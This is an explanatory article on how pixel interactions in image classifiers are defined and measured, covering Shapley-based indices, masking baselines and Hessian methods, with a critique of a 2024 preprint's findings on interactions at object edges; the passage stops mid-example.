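# Edges, textures and pixel interactions in image classifiers

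## What edges, textures, shapes and pixel interactions are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Present-day classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Nobody writes down their rules for telling cats from trucks, so researchers try to recover something like those rules afterwards. One approach is to measure interactions between pairs of pixels. A pair's interaction is the difference between the two pixels' joint effect on the classifier's output and the sum of their separate effects. An outline exists only in how pixels relate to one another, so interactions seem like a natural place to look for evidence that a classifier has learned the shapes of objects and not just their surface patterns.

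Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions in language models, speech models and image classifiers, and concluded that in images they reflect object boundaries. The image results appear only in this preprint, as its peer-reviewed successor, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), covers only text and speech. Several words in the claim about images, especially "edge", have more than one meaning in the literature.

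### How a classifier takes in pixels

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding one number each for red, green and blue. The classifier turns these numbers into one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, including a negative one. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) writes a classifier as a function *f* that maps an image *x* to *K* logits, one per class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

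A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter is a grid of weights, say three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives zero on a patch of even brightness and a large number where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right. Networks learn such filters through training. *Curve Detectors*, a study of individual units in a vision model, reports wide agreement that edge-detecting filters often form in the first convolutional layer. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so their units respond to larger areas of the image.

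A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Distant corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer, but the grid of patches is coarse. In *vividRGB*, Ryo (2026) used a ViT that describes each patch of 16 by 16 pixels with 768 numbers. Ryo gave it either whole nature photographs or small enlarged crops of them, sorted the patch descriptions into six groups, and checked whether the borders between groups fell on colour edges in the photograph. The match was scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the borders hit most of the edges and add few false ones. Average scores for the five types of photograph ranged from 0.028 to 0.076 with whole images and from 0.244 to 0.596 with crops.

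Ryo credits the gain to the narrower view, but the crops also sample the picture more finely, which alone might explain much of the gain. On a frame 1,024 pixels high, the smaller setting cuts out squares of 51 pixels and enlarges them to 384, so one patch covers about two of the original pixels across instead of sixteen. Either way, a ViT's patch descriptions don't necessarily follow the fine edges in an image.

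CNNs and ViTs both contain nonlinear steps, whose output is not proportional to their input. Without these steps, each pixel would contribute to the score independently of the others, so no two pixels would interact.

### Luminance edges and object boundaries

*Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) distinguishes boundaries from edges. A boundary is "a change in pixel ownership from one object or surface to another", while an edge is an abrupt change in a low-level feature such as brightness or colour. The term "luminance edge" below covers changes in either brightness or colour.

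Edges and boundaries can each occur without the other. A zebra has strong luminance edges between its black and white stripes, but Brown University's *Pb-Lite*, a student exercise in boundary detection, notes that people would not count those edges as part of the animal's boundary. A white cat on snow has a boundary, but the brightness hardly changes across much of it. Shadows also produce edges without boundaries, and many of the colour edges in Ryo's photographs come from shadows and surface texture.

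According to Martin and colleagues, the Canny detector, a standard algorithm that marks steps in brightness, marks many false edges inside textured regions and misses the border between two textures of similar average brightness. Their own detector draws a small disc around each pixel, splits it in half at eight different angles, and compares the halves for brightness, colour and texture. They trained it on 12,000 segmentations drawn by people, and it clearly outperformed the older methods. The people did not fully agree with one another, reaching a median score of 0.80 when compared on the same 0-to-1 scale as the detectors. Object boundaries, unlike steps in brightness, are therefore partly a matter of human judgement.

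An algorithm can close some of the gap without training. The one in *Texture Edge detection by Patch consensus (TEP)* (2024) groups a hairy region into one texture, whereas Canny traces the hairs. In the paper's example images, it finds the borders of textures and objects and skips the edges inside a texture. It still does not represent objects, so it would presumably also mark the line between a striped sleeve and a plain collar of the same shirt.

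Studies of interactions near edges sort pixels into edge, foreground and background, where "edge" is supposed to mean the object boundary. An algorithm that sorted pixels by changes in brightness would group a zebra's stripes with its outline. The 2024 preprint uses two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100. MNIST contains handwritten digits with bright strokes on a black background, so practically every luminance edge is an object boundary and vice versa. Tests on these images therefore can't show whether a classifier responds to boundaries or to contrast. CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, offers more chance of telling the two apart.

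### Texture, local shape and global shape

Texture is a repeating local surface pattern that stays recognisable when its pieces are rearranged. If you cut a photograph of leopard fur into tiles and shuffle them, it still looks like leopard fur. Martin and colleagues pass an image through 13 small filters, sort the responses into a few dozen typical patterns, which they call textons, and describe a region by how often each texton occurs in it. These counts don't include position, so shuffling the tiles changes them only slightly, through damage along the cuts.

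Global shape is the arrangement of all the parts into a whole outline, and cutting an image into tiles and shuffling them destroys it. Local shape is the contour of one small part, such as a pointed ear, and it survives shuffling if the part fits inside one tile. A classifier might recognise cats from the contours of their ears and paws without using the arrangement of those parts. Behavioural tests of texture bias, a tendency to classify by surface pattern over shape, need to account for this intermediate case.

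### Spatial frequency

Signal processing also describes images by spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness rises and falls across a picture. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes, and the high ones, which blurring removes, carry fine detail.

It is tempting to match shape with low frequencies and texture with high ones, and Singhvi and colleagues do. They describe a common practice of contrasting the lowest-frequency features, shapes, with the highest-frequency features, textures, and of locating shapes at edge pixels and textures elsewhere. The first half of this has something to it, since the rough layout of a scene survives a good deal of blur. The second half does not work. Consider a row of sharp black and white bars. Up to a constant factor, its brightness along a line is

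sin(*x*) + sin(3*x*)/3 + sin(5*x*)/5 + …

with each term a finer wave than the one before. The first term alone gives a gentle swell from dark to light and back. Every further term steepens the transition, because at the jump all the waves rise together, and a truly sharp jump needs the whole series. A sharp edge therefore contains high frequencies as well as low ones. If one filters out the low frequencies and keeps only the high, what remains of the bars is concentrated at their edges, the very place to which the preprint assigns the lowest frequencies.

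Texture can also have a low or high spatial frequency. A zebra's stripes are wide and low-frequency when the animal fills the frame, and become narrower and higher-frequency as it walks away.

The preprint cites Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for the view that classifiers combine high- and low-frequency features. That paper describes units that respond where high spatial frequency changes to low in a particular direction, which can happen at the border between a detailed object and a blurred background. These frequencies belong to the regions on either side of the transition, so the finding gives no reason to treat edge pixels as low-frequency. The confusion doesn't affect the preprint's measurements, which sort pixels by region and distance rather than frequency, but a result about edge pixels can't be read as a result about low-frequency features.

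### Removing pixels

Attribution scores each input feature, here each pixel, by its contribution to the output. The obvious method is to remove a pixel and measure how far the output drops. A network needs a number in every position, so removing a pixel means overwriting it with a baseline value, such as zero or the average colour. *Seeing Through Distractions* describes the general method, which keeps a chosen set of pixels, replaces all the others with a fixed baseline, and records the logit of the class under study. That class stays the same even if the network would label the masked picture differently. Averaging a pixel's effect over many choices of which others to keep gives its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a team's winnings among the players.

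According to *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024), overwriting a pixel can add a new feature as well as delete information. If the reference value is black, removing one pixel from the flank of a white cat leaves a dark speck with a luminance edge around it, while removing one from the pupil changes nothing. Singhvi and colleagues used the average value of each colour channel, which is less drastic but still leaves a greyish dot on white fur. For ViTs, the same paper avoids the problem by blocking the removed parts from the exchange of information between patches. This exchange takes place between whole patches, so the method can't be used to remove a single pixel.

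Even with a perfect reference value, one score per pixel would not separate the pixel's individual effect from its joint effects with other pixels. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software package for computing interactions, illustrates this with Californian house prices. Of two otherwise similar houses near the ocean, the one close to San Francisco costs $454,000 and the one far from any major centre costs $210,000. Shapley values assign positive contributions to both the longitude and the latitude of the expensive house. When individual and joint effects are calculated separately, longitude keeps a large contribution of its own because it places the house near the coast, but latitude contributes only in combination with longitude.

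### Two pixels that form an eye

Suppose that in a small picture of a cat, one eye occupies just two pixels, a dark one for the pupil and a bright one for the gleam beside it. Either pixel alone adds little to the classifier's score for "cat"; the dark one, for example, could be a speck of dirt. Together they look like an eye, and the score rises by more than the sum of their separate gains. This surplus is a positive interaction. If either pixel were enough for the classifier to detect an eye, adding the second would barely raise the score, and the joint effect would be less than the sum. This is a negative interaction. When the interaction is close to zero, the two pixels contribute almost independently.

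This eye example is invented, but measurements on real faces are consistent with it. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) cites earlier work in which the strongly interacting pixel pairs in face images clustered around the parts of the face. Interactions can also be defined between regions. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), the interaction between mouth and nose is the change in the mouth's importance when the nose is present instead of absent.

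The interaction value of a pair of pixels depends on its context, the set of other pixels left visible during the measurement. Two pixels that strongly affect the classifier's output on an otherwise blank image may add nothing when the rest of the cat is visible. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) therefore sorts interactions by order, the number of pixels in the context. Low-order interactions involve simple combinations with a few other pixels, while high-order interactions involve complex combinations with very many.

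Averaging each pixel's interactions with its near neighbours gives one number per pixel, which can be drawn as a map. Singhvi and colleagues made such maps and found that they resemble the original images, with low values along the edges. The classifiers may have learned to treat outlines differently from everything else, or the maps may only show where the image has edges. The image's pixel values determine how large a change each replacement makes, and a greyish dot beside a sharp step in brightness is a different disturbance from the same dot on a smooth surface, whatever the network has learned. Singhvi and colleagues themselves suggest that a changed pixel near an edge blends into it. An untrained network might therefore produce a similar map. A picture of a zebra could help separate the two explanations, because a classifier that uses boundaries should treat the outline differently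 from the stripes, and contrast alone gives no reason for it to do so.

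## How pixel interactions are defined and calculated

Most measures of pixel interaction are based on running the classifier on four masked copies of the same picture and combining the four scores. The result for a pair of pixels depends on the context, meaning which other pixels are visible, so a single number for the pair requires averaging over many contexts. Different ways of averaging can give the same pair a positive, negative or zero interaction.

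### The second difference

Let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's score for one class, usually the logit, when only the pixels in the set *S* are visible. For two more pixels, *i* and *j*, the second difference is

*v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*).

The last term adds back the score of the context *S* because both single-pixel scores include it, so subtracting them removes it one time too many. Equivalently, the second difference is the amount *i* adds to the score when *j* is visible, minus the amount *i* adds when *j* is masked.

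Suppose the score is 0 when neither pixel is visible and 4 when both are. The interaction then depends on what each pixel achieves alone:

| Pair | Neither | Only *i* | Only *j* | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 |
| Needed together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4 |
| Redundant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 |

The additive pair's second difference is zero only when it is calculated from logits. In a two-class classifier where the other class has a logit of 0, the four scores become probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. Their second difference is −0.28, so the two pixels look partly redundant.

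The sign of an interaction is also hard to interpret without the pixels' separate effects. If two pixels are duplicate evidence against the class, the score might be 0 with neither pixel, −4 with either one alone and −4 with both, which gives a second difference of +4. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) found this pattern in a model of Boston house prices in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. When the predicted price was below average, the features' separate effects were negative and their pairwise interactions were positive. They suspect that the features are correlated and partly substitute for one another.

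Many studies ignore the sign of an interaction. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) used the absolute value as the interaction's strength. They divided photographs of faces into a 16 by 16 grid and coloured each cell by its average strength of interaction with its neighbours. Cells on the face usually had higher values than cells in the background. Such a map cannot show whether neighbouring parts of the face depend on each other or duplicate each other, because +4 and −4 both become 4. Singhvi and colleagues' simplified formula also removes the sign, because it takes the norm (the length) of a vector of second differences.

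### What stands in for a masked pixel

Calculating *v*(*S*) requires a rule for the pixels outside *S*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this rule as often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values, and lists three common versions. The first sets every masked pixel to a fixed reference value. The second fills the masked pixels with values from a collection of other inputs and averages the scores. The third averages only over inputs that agree with the visible pixels.

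These versions can give different answers about whether two pixels interact at all. Suppose a classifier computes 2*x* + 2*y* from two pixels that have equal values in every image, with an average of 0, and both are 1 in the picture under study. With a reference value of 0, the four scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction is 0. If *v* averages over matching images instead, one visible pixel determines the value of the other, so the scores are 0, 4, 4 and 4 and the interaction is −4. The −4 comes from the images, since the classifier only adds. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so this version could show redundancy between neighbours that the classifier treats independently.

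Replacing masked pixels with a fixed reference value *r* avoids this and takes little compute, but the masked images look like nothing in the training data. The measured interaction also depends on the pixel values. For a classifier that computes *c* · *x* · *y* from pixels *x* and *y*, the second difference is *c*(*x* − *r*)(*y* − *r*), which shrinks as either pixel approaches *r*.

### Averaging over contexts

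In a picture of *n* pixels, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² possible contexts. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* defines a pair's interaction of order *m* as the average second difference over all contexts of *m* pixels. Each pair therefore has *n* − 1 interaction values, from order 0, where the rest of the picture is masked, to order *n* − 2, where all of it is visible. The single-number indices are weighted averages of these values and differ only in their weights.

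The Shapley interaction index weights all orders equally. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the index with a random shuffle. They join the two pixels into one block, shuffle the block with the other *n* − 2 pixels, and calculate the second difference with the pixels ahead of the block as the context. The block is equally likely to land in any of *n* − 1 places, so every context size has a total weight of 1/(*n* − 1). The published formula gives the same total, because it weights each context of size *t* by *t*!(*n* − 2 − *t*)!/(*n* − 1)!, and there are (*n* − 2)!/(*t*!(*n* − 2 − *t*)!) contexts of that size. The index also equals the Shapley value of *i* when *j* is always visible, minus the Shapley value of *i* when *j* is always masked.

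For the Shapley Taylor interaction index (STII), which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed as a replacement, the two pixels stay separate in the shuffle. The context consists of the pixels that come before both of them. It has size *t* when the earlier pixel of the pair stands in place *t* + 1, which leaves *n* − 1 − *t* places for the later one. All *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of places are equally likely, so contexts of size *t* have a total weight of

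2(*n* − 1 − *t*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

This also matches the published formula, in which a single context of size *t* has the weight 2 · *t*!(*n* − 1 − *t*)!/*n*!. With four pixels, a context can contain zero, one or two other pixels. The Shapley interaction index gives each of these sizes a total weight of 1/3, while the STII gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

STII favours small contexts, but they are small only relative to the image. With 784 pixels, the average context contains 391 pixels under the Shapley interaction index and about 261 under STII, which is still a third of the picture, scattered at random. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every individual context equally. Contexts of about half the pixels vastly outnumber all others, so about 95% of its weight falls on contexts of between 364 and 418 pixels. None of these indices gives special weight to the almost complete picture, although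 that context is closest to a classifier's normal input. Under STII it gets the least weight of any context size, about three in a million.

### Interactions among more than two pixels

A classifier may respond only when three or more pixels are present together. The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory, isolates such effects. Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, define it as a sum over all subsets of a group, with alternating signs. For three pixels it is

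*v*(*ijk*) − *v*(*ij*) − *v*(*ik*) − *v*(*jk*) + *v*(*i*) + *v*(*j*) + *v*(*k*) − *v*(∅),

where *v*(∅) is the score with every pixel masked. This is the part of the group's score that no smaller subset accounts for. The dividend of a pair is its second difference in the empty context. Adding up the dividends of all subsets of *S*, including the empty one, gives back *v*(*S*) exactly, so the dividends contain everything that masking can reveal about how the classifier treats this picture. Unfortunately there are as many of them as there are ways to mask the picture.

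An index that reports only pairs has to assign the dividends of larger groups to pairs. STII divides each dividend equally among the pairs inside the group. Suppose three corners of a triangle raise the score by 6 when all three are visible and do nothing otherwise. Each pair of corners then has an STII of 2, though no two corners have any effect by themselves. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 3, for a total of 9, which is more than the score increase of 6. The excess grows with the size of the group. If a score of 1 depended on all 784 pixels being present, the pairwise Shapley interaction values would add up to 392.

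Dhamdhere and colleagues designed STII so that its single-pixel effects and pairwise interactions add up exactly to the score of the full picture minus the score of the fully masked one, a property called efficiency. But this means a pair's STII may come from a much larger group of pixels, and you can't tell from the value alone whether it does.

Their paper also uses "order" to mean the number of interacting features rather than the size of the context, so every pairwise interaction in it has order two.

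### Faith-Shap

STII takes each pixel's individual effect from the empty context alone. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Faith-Shap* that this also distorts the pairwise values, because efficiency requires them to make up whatever the individual effects leave out. Faith-Shap instead fits one value per pixel and one per pair so that, for any set of visible pixels, the values for its pixels and pairs add up as closely as possible to the set's score. The fit must be exact for the empty and full pictures. For all other sets, it minimises the squared error, with the most weight on very small and very large sets.

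For pairs, the result is once more a weighted average of second differences. Their formula implies a total weight for contexts of size *t* of

6(*t* + 1)(*n* − 1 − *t*) / ((*n* + 1)*n*(*n* − 1)).

With four pixels the weights are 3/10, 2/5 and 3/10, so contexts of middling size count most.

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a team of eleven people. One person alone achieves nothing. A team of two or more earns 1 per member, minus a penalty *p* for every pair within it, since any two people may fail to cooperate. In the empty context, two people have a second difference of 2 − *p*, because the task needs at least two. If one colleague is already there, it is −1 − *p*, and in every larger team it is −*p*. Applying the weights gives:

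| Penalty *p* | STII | Shapley interaction index | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.191 |

At a penalty of 0.1, the three indices do not all give the interaction the same sign, even though the function is simple enough to work out by hand. Tsai and colleagues regard −*p* as the right answer, and Faith-Shap comes closest to it. Their view is reasonable if larger teams are of most interest. But the positive value in the empty context is also real, and it makes sense to count it, as STII does, if the question is how two people get a task started. For images, the corresponding choice is between measuring how two pixels work together in an almost blank picture and in a largely complete one. The interaction reported for two pixels therefore depends on the index, even if there is no estimation error.

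### Second derivatives

Masking replaces a pixel's value entirely, whereas derivatives measure how the score responds to tiny changes. The mixed second derivative ∂²*f*/∂*x*∂*y* is the rate at which the score's sensitivity to pixel *x* changes as pixel *y* changes. The Hessian is the table of all such derivatives, with a row and a column for every pixel. If *f* is smooth and the other pixels are fixed, the second difference from masking equals the mixed derivative integrated over all values of the two pixels between the reference and the real image. The Hessian is calculated only at the real image, so it needs no reference value.

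In many networks this derivative is useless as it stands, because their nonlinear steps are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its output is made of flat facets that meet at creases, like folded paper. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) note in *SmoothHess* that the Hessian of such a network is zero everywhere except on the creases, where it does not exist.

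The mixed second derivative can miss an interaction between two pixels. Suppose the score is 4 · max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), with each pixel either 0 or 1. The score is 4 when both pixels are 1 and 0 otherwise, so this is the pair from the first table whose pixels are needed together, with a second difference of +4. But the function is constant on one side of the line *x* + *y* = 1 and linear on the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero on both sides. The interaction comes entirely from the change in slope at the line.

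SmoothHess first blurs the function, replacing the score at each point by its average under Gaussian noise, and then takes the second derivative of the blurred function. The order matters because averaging the Hessian of the original function over many slightly noisy copies of the image would only average zeros. Blurring first spreads each crease over its surroundings. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each pixel gives a mixed derivative of about 0.83 at the point where both pixels are 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the blurred crease hardly reaches that point and the derivative is practically zero, so the user's choice of noise level determines which creases affect the result.

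SmoothHess estimates the interaction between two pixels without calculating the blurred function itself. It adds random noise to the image and calculates the network's ordinary gradient at the noisy image. It then multiplies the noise in one pixel by the gradient for the other, divides by the variance of the noise, and averages the result over many samples. The average is positive if brightening the first pixel tends to make the score more sensitive to the second.

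An older remedy replaces every ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(*βz*))/*β*, which rounds off the ReLU's corner. A smaller *β* makes the curve gentler. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) makes this replacement in a trained network without retraining it. Torop and colleagues object that rounding each unit gives only coarse control over how the output changes. They tested SmoothHess and SoftPlus on a small network that had memorised a function whose mixed derivative was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around a point. A method that weights all directions equally should give the average, 2.5. SmoothHess did so except at the lowest noise levels, while SoftPlus did so only within a narrow range of *β*. Mehrotra and colleagues also found SoftPlus noisy and chose a different rounded curve for H-Sets.

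Smooth functions can have flat regions too. Janizek and colleagues consider a network that responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. If that response is 4, the second difference is 0 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −8. But the network's output has levelled off at all four combinations of inputs, so the Hessian there is zero. Their method, Integrated Hessians, looks beyond the image itself by following a straight line from a reference image *r* to the real image *x*. For pixels *i* and *j* it calculates

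(*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*)(*xⱼ* − *rⱼ*) ∫∫ *αβ* · ∂²*f*(*r* + *αβ*(*x* − *r*))/∂*xᵢ*∂*xⱼ* d*α* d*β*,

with *α* and *β* each running from 0 to 1. The formula comes from applying Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along the same line, to its own output. In the example it detects the negative interaction that the plain Hessian misses. On two synthetic datasets with five inputs and known interactions, it also ranked the pairs more accurately than the competing methods, though five independent inputs are a long way from an image.

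Integrated Hessians uses a reference image again, but it doesn't measure the interaction in many different contexts. Along the line from the reference to the image, all pixels fade in together, so the context is always a paler or darker version of the whole picture. Its values are also on a different scale from second differences. For a score of 4*xy* with both pixels at 1 and a reference of 0, the second difference is 4. Integrated Hessians assigns 1 to the pair in each of its two orderings and the remaining 2 to the pixels individually. One can compare how the methods rank pairs, but hardly the values themselves.

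### The cost, and ways to reduce it

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and so 784 × 783/2 = 306,936 pairs. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels and 523,776 pairs, if the three colour values of a pixel count as one feature. Each pair of MNIST pixels has 2⁷⁸² contexts, a number with 236 digits, so exact calculation is infeasible for any index that covers all contexts.

The usual solution is to sample. For STII, one repeatedly shuffles the pixels and takes the context that each shuffle gives each pair. With 100 contexts per pair and four runs of the network per context, a single MNIST image would need about 123 million runs. Reusing masked images across pairs within a shuffle reduces the total to about 31 million. Janizek and colleagues tried to estimate the Shapley interaction index from 200 samples on a small network with 500 inputs. They did not finish the run, which would have taken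 an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples. Integrated Hessians scaled better because graphics processors can calculate many second derivatives in parallel.

Sampling also adds noise, which becomes bias when one takes absolute values. Suppose the second differences of a pair average 0 across contexts, with a standard deviation of 4. An estimate from 100 contexts will typically be off by 0.4 in either direction. These errors cancel when averaged over many such pairs, but if one takes absolute values first, the average is about 0.32 even though every true value is zero. A part of the image where second differences merely vary more would then seem to interact more strongly.

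Another option is to measure fewer pairs, such as only pixels within two rows and two columns of each other. An MNIST image has 8,586 of these pairs, less than 3% of the total. This suits questions about local structure but leaves out interactions between distant parts of an outline. Dhamdhere and colleagues used an attribution method to select a few influential features, then applied the exact formula to those, which takes only 1,024 runs for ten features. This method can miss features that matter only jointly. For example, the two inputs in the network of Janizek and colleagues both receive an attribution of zero when they are on together.

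One can also use features larger than a pixel. The 16 by 16 grid used by Zhang and colleagues has 32,640 pairs of cells, whatever the resolution of the photograph. The *Taxonomy* used a finer 32 by 32 grid, which has as many pairs of cells as a CIFAR-100 image has pairs of pixels. For MoXI, a recent method based on patches, the number of runs grows only with the square of the number of patches. But a patch on the outline of an animal contains some animal, some background and the edge between them, so its interactions can't be assigned to any one of the three.

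Superpixels, irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels, follow the contours of the picture, so each one mixes fewer surfaces. But they are worse for research on edges, because the algorithm that draws the regions has already located the luminance edges. A map coloured region by region will show those edges no matter what the classifier does.

### What a low value can mean

Pixels can have a low interaction and still be important. If two pixels each add 2 to the score regardless of the other, their interaction is zero, yet they may be among the most important in the picture. Singhvi and colleagues infer from low interactions near object boundaries that pixels there have little individual influence on the meaning of their surroundings. But low interactions are equally compatible with pixels that have a strong influence and whose effects simply add up. Distinguishing the two cases requires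 measuring the pixels' separate effects.

The interaction is also zero when at least one of the two pixels has no effect on the score, and all the Shapley-based indices guarantee this. A pixel can have no effect because the classifier ignores it, or because it already equals the reference value and masking it changes nothing. With a black reference, every black background pixel in MNIST has an interaction of exactly zero with every other pixel, even if the classifier depends heavily on the background being black.

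Positive and negative interactions can cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a majority vote. With three voters, the output is 1 if at least two vote yes. For any two voters, the second difference is +1 when the third votes no, because both are needed for a majority. It is −1 when the third votes yes, because either one is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to 0 for every pair, even though every pair interacts in every context. STII weights them by 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 1/3.

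Second differences of opposite sign cancel when averaged across contexts, so the absolute value has to be taken for each context before averaging, not after. The *Taxonomy* measures cancellation among contexts of the same size by dividing the absolute value of the summed second differences by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all contexts agree in sign and 0 if they cancel completely. In ResNet-family image classifiers with standard three-by-three filters, the ratio was lower for middle orders than for low ones. A small average from medium-sized contexts is therefore weaker evidence that two pixels act independently than an equally small one from nearly blank pictures.

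## Direct measurement of interactions near edges, in foregrounds and in backgrounds

In the 2024 preprint *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues sorted pixels into edge, foreground and background and compared their interactions in two experiments. They found that edge pixels interact less with their neighbours than other pixels do, and that an edge pixel interacts most strongly with nearby pixels inside the object. They did not test their explanations for these results.

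### Images, models and formula

The team used two pretrained ViTs from Hugging Face, a website for sharing trained models. One classifies MNIST digits and the other classifies CIFAR-100 photographs. The team took 100 images from different classes in each dataset. They masked a pixel by setting each colour channel to its mean value.

Their measure is a scaled second difference. In the 2025 version of the work, Singhvi and colleagues write it as

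‖φ(∅) − φ(*A*) − φ(*B*) + φ(*A*, *B*)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖,

where φ(∅) is the model's output with nothing removed, φ(*A*) is the output with *A* removed, and φ(*A*, *B*) is the output with both removed. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a classifier, the output has one entry per class. An interaction that changes the score for "bus" therefore counts as much as one that changes the score for "skunk", even in a picture of a skunk.

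Dividing by a length comes from *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), a study of an older kind of language model that reads a sentence one word at a time. Saphra and Lopez divided by the joint contribution of the two words whose interaction they were measuring, while the formula above divides by the output for the whole input. This difference matters when some pixels have weaker effects than others.

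Suppose a classifier's output for the full picture is 10. Removing either of two weak pixels lowers it to 9.9, and removing both lowers it to 9.7. The second difference is 10 − 9.9 − 9.9 + 9.7 = −0.1, and dividing its size by the full output gives a scaled interaction of 0.01. If removing either of two strong pixels lowers the output to 9, and removing both lowers it to 7, the second difference is −1 and the scaled interaction is 0.1. In both cases the interaction is a third of the pair's joint effect, so the pairs would score equally on a scale like that of Saphra and Lopez. Dividing by the full output instead gives the strong pair a score ten times higher. Low values at edges could therefore mean that edge pixels have weak effects, that their effects are closer to additive, or both.

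The team also standardised each image's outputs, because some images have stronger interactions than others. Standardising usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If they did this to the interaction values, the ranking of pixels within an image would stay the same, but zero would mean an average pair rather than an independent one. The results would then show that edge pixels rank below other pixels, but not that their interactions are small in absolute terms.

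### The average interaction around each pixel

In the first experiment, the team averaged each pixel's interactions with the other pixels in the 5 × 5 square centred on it, then drew the averages as a map. Away from the image border, each average covers 24 pairs.

The maps resemble the original images mainly because edge pixels had much lower averages than pixels in the object or the background. Inside the object, the values rose with distance from the nearest edge. The preprint gives no numerical measure of how closely the maps match the images.

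According to the team, an edge defines the structure of its surroundings, so changing one pixel near it does not alter how the classifier interprets the area. The changed pixel blends in, like the speckles that image compression leaves around sharp edges. Far from an edge, a changed pixel stands out and might be meaningful.

If so, removing a single edge pixel should change the output less than removing one from the middle of the object. The formula already requires these outputs, but the preprint does not report the comparison.

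The same preprint explains low interactions in language models differently. In an appendix, the team reports that pieces of the same word interact less than adjacent pieces of text do on average. The team suggests that the rest of the word makes each piece easy to guess, so restoring it adds little information. This explanation does not fit the image maps, where interactions are lowest at edges and higher in smooth areas, even though a pixel's neighbours make its colour easy to guess in smooth areas.

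A likely reason is that the language model in that appendix was trained to fill in blanks and has a special symbol for missing text. An image classifier instead gets a grey dot, with nothing to indicate that the dot stands for missing information. High interactions in smooth areas may then reflect how the classifier reacts to the dots.

Older work gives the team's explanation some indirect support. In *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels* (2016), researchers replaced sets of pixels with other values and measured the drop in a classifier's score, repeating this 200 times for each image and class. Replacing the pixels that attribution methods ranked as relevant lowered the score more than replacing the pixels that people had marked as object boundaries. The researchers concluded that classifiers rely considerably on textures and on edges inside objects.

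This fits the idea that single boundary pixels have little influence, but the comparison is with pixels that attribution methods had picked out as important. Boundary pixels could matter less than those and still matter more than the average foreground pixel. The weight on internal edges is also hard to explain by blending, because a changed pixel should blend into an edge inside an object as easily as into its outline.

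Part of the rise in interactions towards the middle of the object may come from the averaging, which can make values rise with distance from an edge even if the classifier treats all foreground pixels alike. For example, a straight vertical edge might be one pixel wide, with an interaction of 1 for pairs that include an edge pixel and 3 for all other pairs. A pixel on the edge then has an average of 1. One or two pixels away, the square still contains five edge pixels, so the average is (5 × 1 + 19 × 3)/24, or about 2.6. At three or more pixels away, the average is 3.

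The strokes of an MNIST digit are only a few pixels wide, so hardly any foreground pixel is more than two pixels from an edge. On these images, the averaging alone could produce much of the rise. But it could not make interactions low at edge pixels, or keep them rising deep inside a large object in a CIFAR-100 photograph.

### Edge pixels paired with other pixels

In the second experiment, the team paired edge pixels with other edge pixels, foreground pixels and background pixels. Interactions weaken with distance, so they compared only pairs with the same Manhattan distance (the number of rows between two pixels plus the number of columns).

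In both datasets, an edge pixel interacted most strongly with nearby foreground pixels. As the distance grew, all the interactions fell and the three kinds of pair became similar. The team suggest that the model might use nearby foreground pixels to infer where the boundary runs, though neither experiment tests this. They also suggest that distant pixels contribute about equally to this inference wherever they lie.

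There is a simpler explanation. The first experiment had already found that foreground pixels away from the edge interact strongly with their neighbours in general. They could therefore have higher interactions with edge pixels too, without any special link between the inside of an object and its outline. Suppose each pixel has a strength of 1 on an edge, 2 in the background and 3 in the foreground, and the interaction of a nearby pair is the product of the two strengths:

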